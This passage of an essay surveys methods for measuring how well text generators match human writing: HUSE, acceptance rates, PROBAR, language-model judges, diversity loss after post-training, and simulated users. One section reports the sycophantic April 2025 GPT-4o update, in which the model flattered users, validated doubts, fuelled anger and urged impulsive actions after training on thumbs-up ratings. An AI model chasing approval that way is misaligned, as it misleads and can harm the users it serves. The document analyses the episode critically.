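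It is easy to compute p for a model that writes from left to right, but nobody can compute q, so the researchers asked 20 crowd workers to rate how "typical" each text was from 1 to 5. On sentences from Reddit, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency. Each text becomes a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log-probability under the model divided by its length.

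The researchers collected 100 human and 100 generated texts for each task. To classify a text, they looked at the 16 points nearest to it and guessed that it came from the same source as most of them. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses.

They also ran the classifier on the ratings alone, and call twice that error rate HUSE-Q, for quality. A low value means that raters responded differently to human and generated texts. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate, the model must be neglecting some of the texts that people write. The measure of diversity is therefore

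HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

which is 1 when the probabilities add nothing.

Two of the model's headlines from the study illustrate the difference. At a temperature of 1, its headline for a story about new vaccines ended in "effective against go-it-alone study says". Raters gave this an average of 2.6 and the human headline 4.3, so the ratings were enough to separate them. At a temperature of 0.7, the model's headline about an American football team that had dismissed its president and the human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", both averaged 4.3. But the model would almost never have written "front office", so the low probability it assigned to that headline shows that a human wrote it.

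| Task | How the model chose its text | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies | Temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | Temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | Copying the best match from the training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
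| Single news sentences | Temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

(The paper prints a HUSE-D of 1.02 for the news sentences, but its formula gives 0.98.)

At the lower temperature, HUSE for headlines fell by half because the model had stopped writing many of the headlines that people write. A researcher with only ratings would have concluded that the lower temperature nearly solved headline writing, since HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92. With 200 texts, each HUSE value is uncertain by up to about ±0.14, so the drop for headlines is clear, but the drop for Reddit replies could be chance.

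A classifier with imperfect information makes more mistakes than the best possible one, so HUSE tends to overstate how similar the two sources are. A low value is therefore good evidence of a difference. For the headlines at 0.7, it implies that e is at least about 0.74. But a high value, such as 0.86 for news sentences, doesn't show that the remaining difference is small.

The human ratings in HUSE are of how typical a reply is, so HUSE doesn't measure acceptance either. A gentle refusal of a marriage proposal may be less typical than "yes" and still be a good reply. HUSE-Q penalises any difference between the ratings of human and generated replies, whichever people prefer. If raters scored every generated reply above every human one, the classifier would separate them perfectly and HUSE-Q would be 0, as it would be for gibberish.

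### Why average ratings reward repetition

The headlines show a weakness of every average of scores for single texts. Suppose raters give three good replies scores of 4.8, 4.5 and 4.4. A generator that uses all three equally often averages 4.57, while one that always gives the first reply averages 4.8. Franca and Tong state the general rule for any score s:

Σ_y p(y) s(y) ≤ max_y s(y)

The two sides are equal only if every text the generator writes has the highest score. This holds whether s is a human rating, a sentiment score or the expected share of wins against fixed opponents. Generative perplexity rewards repetition for the same reason, with s as the log-probability under the scoring model. When there are prompts, a generator gets the highest average by repeating its highest-scoring reply to each prompt.

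The acceptance rate A(p) is also an average of this kind, but a yes-or-no judgement makes the problem milder. All accepted replies count equally, so varying among them neither raises nor lowers the rate. A developer who looks only at acceptance therefore can't tell whether the generator can produce one good reply or fifty. This hardly matters to a user who asks once how long to boil an egg, but it matters a great deal to a novelist who asks for ten plots or a social scientist who wants to simulate a population.

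Franca and Tong's benchmark includes a real example, the diffusion model CoBit-M. Its texts shared many more word sequences with one another than human texts did (Self-BLEU of 0.545 versus 0.050), and it had the worst average rank of the 12 trained generators on six measures of fit. But Nemotron, a language model that compared two texts at a time, ranked it third.

### Next words, where exact comparison is possible

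HUSE relies on typicality ratings because the probability of a whole human reply is unknown. For single words, researchers can estimate the human probabilities directly. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people suggested the next word for each of 2,687 openings of English passages. Many people suggest the same word, so the researchers could compare the share of people who chose each word with its share of model samples, and calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions.

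When they split the people into two groups, the distance between them averaged 0.42. Much of this may be noise, since each group had only about 20 people per opening. The distance from people was 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. For the version of ChatGPT available at the time, it was 0.76 when they prompted it 40 separate times and 0.82 when they asked it once for a list of 40 words. Training GPT-2 further on other passages from the corpus did not help.

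To find out what a gap of 0.2 means in practice, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% of them before the distances looked like those between two groups of people. GPT-2 did worse when people disagreed and better when the opening left few options, such as when it had to complete a fixed combination of verb and preposition.

Expected calibration error, a more common measure, gave the opposite result. It compares a model's confidence in its most likely answer with how often that answer is right. With the passage's actual next word as the right answer, GPT-2 had an error of 0.02 and people had an error of 0.14. But the measure counts ordinary disagreement between people as a mistake. This is clearest when the right answer is the word people chose most often. People's top answer is then right by definition, but on average only about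 40% of them gave it, so their error is 0.60.

The same 40% shows that poor fit can be harmless. A program that always gave the most popular word would be at an average distance of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 from people. This is hardly better than GPT-2, but readers would presumably accept nearly all of the program's words. So even an exact measurement of fit can't show whether a model's words are bad or only distributed differently. Ilia and Aziz write that for longer text, researchers also need acceptability judgements, or a reliable automatic substitute, to assess the fit at all.

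### The share of adequate answers

Ilia and Aziz built such a substitute in their December 2024 paper. Their method, PROBAR, estimates the acceptance rate A(p) for a prompt from ten sampled responses, and they use it to predict whether a model's answer is reliable.

The method they wanted to improve on is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2022. It sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if a classifier finds that each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

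SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the model is likely to be wrong. This makes sense for "What is the capital of France?", which has one right answer, but is misleading for "What is a date?", which has several. The table gives made-up samples that fit four of Ilia and Aziz's imaginary systems.

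| Ten answers to "What is a date?" | Semantic entropy | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Two each: a calendar day, a fruit, a romantic meeting, the person one meets, a booked concert | 1.61 | 100% |
| Two each: a calendar day, a fruit, a kind of boat, a unit of weight, a river in Peru | 1.61 | 40% |
| Ten times: a calendar day | 0 | 100% |
| Nine times: a kind of boat; once: a calendar day | 0.33 | 10% |

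The share of adequate answers separates good systems from bad ones, but it does not distinguish a system that gives five meanings from one that gives only the calendar day. Ilia and Aziz suggest that it may be useful to combine this share with entropy. When entropy is high, a high share would indicate that the model captures the variety of good answers, and a low share would indicate that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

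They tested PROBAR on four OPT models with between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters. The prompts came from three datasets:

- Abg-COQA, with 246 test questions about short passages, half of them ambiguous
- AmbigQA, with 1,070 ambiguous questions of general knowledge
- the Provo Corpus, with 100 openings and 100 cases in which the model saw the wrong opening

For the questions, Ilia and Aziz checked how well each measure predicted whether the model's greedy answer was right. They scored this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and the model's own assessment of its answer in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous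 questions, where semantic entropy should work best. They think this is because PROBAR detects when a model confidently repeats a wrong answer.

Semantic entropy remains a common baseline. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 for it on five datasets with Falcon-7B, so it is much better than guessing but still misses many errors.

PROBAR can only be as good as its judge. On Abg-COQA, the judge was a Mistral language model with 12 billion parameters. Ilia and Aziz compared its verdicts with their own on ten answers to each of 50 questions, and about 76% matched. Many of its errors cancelled out in the overall share of answers accepted. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted 41% of the smallest OPT model's answers and 56% of the largest one's, while the researchers accepted 36% and 53%.

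The judge's errors did not cancel out for next words. Ilia and Aziz checked 100 words, half of them from cases with the wrong opening, and rejected 28. The same kind of calculation implies that the judge accepted 23 of those 28. Its acceptance rate would have been 92%, compared with the researchers' 72%.

The effect of such a judge is easy to work out. If it accepts a share t of adequate responses and a share f of inadequate ones, it reports an acceptance rate of

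t · A + f · (1 − A)

The measured difference between two generators is therefore the true difference multiplied by t − f. The judge of next words had a t of 0.96 and an f of 0.82, so a true difference of 20 percentage points would look like less than 3. The order of the generators would stay the same as long as t and f were the same for both. A lenient judge can therefore be good enough to rank prompts or models but useless for estimating how many responses people would accept.

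### Distance from plausible replies

Judging every response takes a lot of work, and distances between texts may provide some of the same information. Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, had language models generate between 10 and 100 alternative replies to a conversation. They defined a reply's information value as its distance from these alternatives in words, syntax and meaning. If people judge a reply by whether it resembles something they might expect, replies with higher information value should get lower ratings.

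The researchers used existing plausibility ratings for turns from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed phone calls, and DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations. There were 100 rated items from each, with three to six raters per item. They also used 500 Wikipedia sentences, most of them damaged by automatic translation into another language and back. For comparison, they calculated the surprisal of the words under a language model. The table shows the strongest rank correlation with the ratings for each approach.

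| Texts | Distance from alternatives | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | −0.70 (meaning) | −0.51 |
| DailyDialog | −0.58 (meaning) | −0.46 |
| Wikipedia sentences | −0.23 (syntax) | −0.56 |

Distance in meaning predicted the ratings of conversation better than surprisal did, while surprisal was much better at detecting clumsy translations. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best of many settings. Across all settings, the correlations between distance in meaning and the ratings ranged from about −0.4 to −0.7 on Switchboard and from −0.3 to −0.6 on DailyDialog.

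Unlike sentiment or readability, this distance depends on the message that the reply answers. On DailyDialog, adding it to a statistical model of the ratings improved the log-likelihood by 30.4. When the language model generated the alternatives for a different conversation, the improvement was only 2.9. For distance in syntax, using the right conversation made hardly any difference (6.7 against 6.2).

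The distance to the closest alternative also worked better than the average distance to all of them. Apparently it's enough for a reply to resemble one thing people might say, even if it differs from most of the others. Cross-variability, by contrast, pools the distances to all the human replies. A developer looking for bad replies would probably do better to measure how far each one is from its nearest human reply.

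The test was fairly easy, however. For each conversation, raters saw the real next turn and nine turns picked at random from the rest of the corpus. A measure can do well on this test by detecting that a reply belongs to a different conversation, and that might have been enough to catch DialoGPT's remark about a plot. "I don't need your love" is on topic, and the correlations do not show whether the distance would catch it. DialoGPT was also one of the models that generated the alternatives, so they can contain faults too. If one alternative is a cold reply, another cold reply will be close to it and look plausible.

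### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly let a language model judge which text is better. Franca and Tong gave four of these judges the same pairs of texts. The judges could pick a winner or answer that both texts were good or both bad. They saw every pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever text comes first. The table compares the judges' rankings of the 12 trained generators with the ranking by people. The paper gives the correlation for Nemotron, and the other correlations are calculated from its published ratings.

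| Judge | Pairs without a winner | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 22% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 58% | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93% | −0.08 |

With only 12 generators, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the order of the first three judges is unreliable. Some of the disagreement may also come from faults that appear after the 35 words that people read.

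MiniMax's ranking of the 21 sources is nearly worthless. It placed random draws from the 64 most common tokens third and a conventional language model twentieth. But MiniMax almost always labelled both texts bad, and for many of these texts that may well be true. A ranking can't show whether MiniMax is too harsh or simply applies a high standard. To find out, someone would have to compare its labels for single texts with people's yes-or-no judgements.

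Judges can also value different qualities from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, studied six judges, including GPT-4.1 and two smaller models built for judging. They assume that each response has a hidden human score Z_h, and that the judge's score is

Z_j = β Z_h + γ · X

where X lists features of the response, such as its length. If a feature's γ is negative, people value that feature more than the judge does.

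On 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, γ was negative for length (between −0.54 and −2.05) and creativity (between −0.32 and −1.27) and positive for bold text (between 0.25 and 0.77) for all six judges. In a second dataset, people also valued positive sentiment more than the judges did.

The result for length is surprising, because earlier work found that language models favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier work compared whole systems instead of single responses. Their coefficients describe associations, so longer answers may have differed from shorter ones in some other way the researchers did not measure.

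*Judging the Judges* (2026), a smaller study, provides some support for the preference for formatting. Two people compared 30 pairs of texts, each with one version in plain prose and one in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of about 13 percentage points. Four of the five language models tested chose it more often than the two people did.

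High overall agreement can hide such problems. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had three models score whether two database entries describe the same thing. Across 102 pairs, their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.92 with two people's scores. Among the 50 pairs that did match, the correlations fell to between 0.23 and 0.41 when the prompt revealed the right answer. The people had given all of these pairs high scores, which left little variation for a correlation to measure. Still, most of the overall agreement came from separating obvious matches from obvious mismatches, much as the ratings in *Information Value* mostly separated real replies from random ones.

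A developer can correct some of a judge's bias with a small number of human labels. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their model to between 20 and 320 human judgements, without using any features of the text. On both datasets, the corrected verdicts predicted people's ratings better than the raw verdicts did. But a correction may not carry over to a different kind of text. Among only the technical questions from Chatbot Arena, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the judges' preferences and people's, although the smaller sample also made differences harder to detect.

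## Assistants that people prefer although they do not write like people

Readers may also like replies that fit human statistics badly. This is common with current assistants, because their developers train them on what people choose as well as on what people write. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of language models, from the base model to the finished assistants. They generated 16 stories per prompt with each model. A language model acting as judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the average distance in meaning between stories for the same prompt fell by 63%, from 0.54 to 0.20.

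The wording did not become more uniform. In one of the assistants, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. That assistant told similar stories in varied words, so a measure of wording alone would have shown a gain in variety. Karouzos and colleagues compared the assistants with the base model and not with people, so their figures show that the stories became less varied but not how far they were from human ones.

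### From what people write to what they choose

A base model learns to predict text, most of it by people. Developers then usually train it on examples of good replies, and after that on choices between pairs of replies. In the last step, common methods look for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the model before this step, r is a reward estimated from the choices, and β sets the penalty for moving away from p₀. The best solution is

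p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply y, 20% prefer y′, and p₀ gives both replies the same probability. The standard model of such choices sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes y 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as often as y′, or 99.9999% of the time. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.1 gives the mildest effect in that range. Real training may stop before it reaches the best solution, but it pushes in this direction.

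Annotators' choices may also favour conventional writing. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. If familiarity adds b · log p₀(y | x) to the reward, where p₀ is the original model's probability, training raises p₀ to the power 1 + b/β. When b equals β, the original probabilities are squared and rescaled, so two equally good phrasings that the model used 60% and 40% of the time would appear 69% and 31% of the time.

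Training on examples can also reduce a model's variety in meaning, before preference training begins. One line of Olmo 3 models lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from examples written by two other language models, and only another 4 percentage points during preference training. A second line, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38% in the first stage and another 23 points in the second. The stage at which models lose variety therefore depends on the training data as well as the method.

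### A slightly less human tone

Preference data also contain information about the tone that people like. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used such data to test the common assumption that users want chatbots to sound human. Their score, HumT, compares the probability of a text s after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

HumT(s) = log( (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) )

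GPT-2 supplies the probabilities, using at most the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" scores above 0, because in GPT-2's training data people say hello far more often than things do. Computer code scores below 0. Replies with many pronouns and warm words tend to score high, and long analytical ones tend to score low. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores with the judgements of four annotators, and texts the annotators considered human-like scored higher on average.

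The researchers then scored replies from five preference datasets. Three are collections for training assistants, and two record how people compared models in use. One of the five, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from an AI. In all five, the preferred replies had a lower average HumT than the rejected ones. The gap was largest in PRISM, where about 1,500 people from 75 countries compared more than 20 models. The averages were 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones, although one sentence of the paper swaps the two. Since HumT is a logarithm, these averages correspond to ratios of 1.04 and 1.08, which makes the preferred replies about 4% less human-like. The exception was greetings, which people seemed to like slightly more human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

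A user asked two models how old they were. One answered "i am 30 years old", and the other explained that it was an AI without a physical form. The user preferred the second answer. The first would be normal from a person, but no machine can truthfully give it. Gros and colleagues' raters objected to much of the Reddit data for the same reason.

In other pairs, the preferred reply was more useful. When a user asked how to animate something on a web page, the preferred reply gave instructions, while the rejected one was a request for more context. A preference for useful answers could therefore produce a gap in HumT even if nobody cared about tone.

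To test the tone more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply had the lower HumT. Crowd workers then compared the trained and original models' replies to 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training on preferred replies of any kind might have produced even this small lead. The result is better evidence that a less human tone barely reduces approval than that people want it. Some workers liked the trained model's replies for being more to the point, and one objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry". Others chose the original because it was "friendly" or "engaging".

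Text can have a low HumT and still resemble human writing. People's answers scored higher than models' answers to the same prompts, but ordinary web pages, which are also mostly human writing, scored lower than the models' output. Lowering the score makes replies less like human conversation and more like impersonal human writing.

### The distance between assistants and people

Stronger evidence of poor fit comes from psychology experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model gives to the responses of real participants. They collected transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants in all, and compared base models with the assistants developers had made from them.

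The base model fitted people better in almost every comparison. The average loss of fit was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. This loss is small but growing. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models continued to improve.

Binz and colleagues found that an assistant's favourite answer matches people's responses less often than the base model's does. Assistants therefore can't fit people badly only because they give their favourite answer too often. The additional training must also change which answers they favour. The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning removes some of the mental shortcuts and biases that base models learn from human text.

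Assistants' answers also vary less than those of a group of people, sometimes far less. *CogGym*, a collection of 258 experiments, found that GPT-5.2 reached 72% of human variability and Claude Opus only 10%. This difference does not show in their average answers. On the text experiments, the averages from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 explained about the same share of the variance in people's averages (R² of 0.51 and 0.55). *CogGym* estimates that a second group of people would reach 0.93.

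*CogGym* also asked the models to estimate how a group of people would answer. On text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median divergence from the human distribution (0 is a perfect match) was 0.29 when its own answers were sampled repeatedly and 0.11 when it estimated the group's answers. Gemini can therefore describe much of the human variety that its own answers lack. Nearly all the models in *CogGym* had gone through assistant training, so the experiments do not show how much of the missing variety the base models had. The experiments also measured ratings and choices, such as how much blame somebody deserves, and variety in free text may differ.

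### Simulated users

The loss of fit matters most when a model stands in for people. Binz and colleagues hope that accurate simulations could help psychiatrists practise on difficult cases or let governments anticipate how the public will respond to a policy. Developers also use simulated users to test chatbots, and a good test includes users who are vague or uncooperative or who go off topic.

Assistant models are unusually cooperative when they simulate users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives an example from a travel-planning task. The user has a private list of wishes, and the travel assistant opens by asking how the user is. The human user answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." A base model gave nearly the same answer. A model trained to follow instructions also said it was good, but immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor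 seating. A travel agent might welcome a customer like this, but a chatbot tested only on such customers would never have to find out what a user wants.

Across several model families, the instruction-trained simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. A language model counted the wishes and detected them more easily when the simulator copied the wording of its list, which inflated the higher figures.

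The researchers also compared generated user messages with human ones from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations. The base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97, close to the maximum overlap with human text. The scores fell substantially after instruction training, by amounts that varied across the collections.

To recover the fit, the researchers combined the two kinds of model. In their tandem method, a base model writes several candidate messages, and an instruction-trained model picks the one that best suits the conversation but cannot change its wording. The tandem's MAUVE scores were almost the same as the base models', and its messages were nearly as varied. Variety could have fallen, because always picking the message with the highest score tends to favor repetition, and a larger pool of candidates might make this worse.

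Selection helped with the course of the conversation, which MAUVE does not measure. The researchers labelled what each turn did, such as making a request or giving information, and compared sequences of three turns with human sequences. The divergence was 0.28 for the tandem, about 0.33 for the larger base models, and 0.32 to 0.39 for the models with further training. These measures are all automatic, and without human judgements of the messages, it is unclear how often people would accept them as replies.

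People's impressions would not be enough to test a simulator either. The researchers discuss an experiment in which judges compared a GPT model with a real person and took the model for the human 70% of the time. They point out that the judges could tell the two apart quite well but mislabeled which was which. A model can win this kind of comparison by always giving the most human-sounding reply, but real people sometimes say odd things, and a simulator has to reproduce those too.

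Someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form wants a correct answer, not a random draw from the answers that people would give, many of which would be wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Relying too heavily on people's approval can make an assistant worse. OpenAI relied heavily on approval when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

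For the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

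In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second post, it added that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and stop a release if testers' impressions are poor, even when the comparisons with users look good.

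This is the company's own account, and neither post gives figures from the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users favoured the update or how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But the episode shows that the acceptance function a(x, y) is ambiguous, because the same person can judge a reply differently at different times. A user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their plan to quit a job, and a month later regret quitting. More thumbs ratings would measure the user's first reaction more precisely, but they would not capture the later regret.

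The users' approval of the flattering model is also consistent with the HumT results, because a person can find "happy to help" tiresome and still enjoy being told that they are right.

### Whether generators should vary as much as people

Giulianelli and colleagues use human variability as the target because they want to know whether text generators are good statistical models of human writing. That target makes sense for their purpose, but they note that "desirable levels of variability may deviate from human statistics for specific applications".

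Slocum and colleagues argue that assistants need some of this variety too. They imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality where 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest choose one of three other policies. An assistant that recommends the higher minimum wage 99% of the time would give its users a distorted picture of public opinion. One could object that an assistant can describe all four policies in a single reply, which would inform each user better than recommending one at random.

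Their second argument is about difficult problems. Suppose 60% of the solutions people prefer for geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less popular technique solves a particular problem, a model that always uses the popular one will fail however many times it tries.

A lack of variety can also harm people collectively even when each of them is satisfied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, a change that a reader judging one story at a time cannot notice.

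However, some human variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of variety from training remained when they counted only correct outputs. On a set of programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from the disappearance of wrong answers. After the same training, 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, so there the models had mostly lost variety among correct replies.

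Disagreement between raters is ambiguous in the same way. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of this may be random error, in which case favouring the majority corrects mistakes, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method with a separate setting for variety, which could turn the 80% preference in their example into 80% of the replies. But their best results came from a compromise between this proportional setting and ordinary preference training.

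Developers who do want human levels of variety can get closer to them by training models further on human responses. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two responses to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are, and divided the model's figure by the human one. On survey questions, three of four instruction-trained models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning that their responses varied less than people's. After further training on enough human responses, all four were close to 1. On programming tasks, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training on human solutions moved them towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Low variety is therefore avoidable in language models. Like self-variability, though, the ratio does not measure whether the responses are good.

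One can also calculate how much misfit the removal of bad replies justifies. Imagine a generator that copies people exactly, except that it never writes a reply that people would reject. Its distribution is

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · a(x, y) / A(q)

where a is 1 for accepted replies and 0 for the others. If people accept 92% of human replies, the generator moves the remaining 8% of the probability onto accepted replies. Its total variation distance from people is therefore e = 1 − A(q) = 0.08. If e is larger, the generator must also have changed the relative frequencies of the acceptable replies, or added replies that people would not write. An assistant may be better for it, for instance if it explains a tax rule more clearly than most people could. For a simulator, even the 0.08 is an error, because real people sometimes write replies that others reject.
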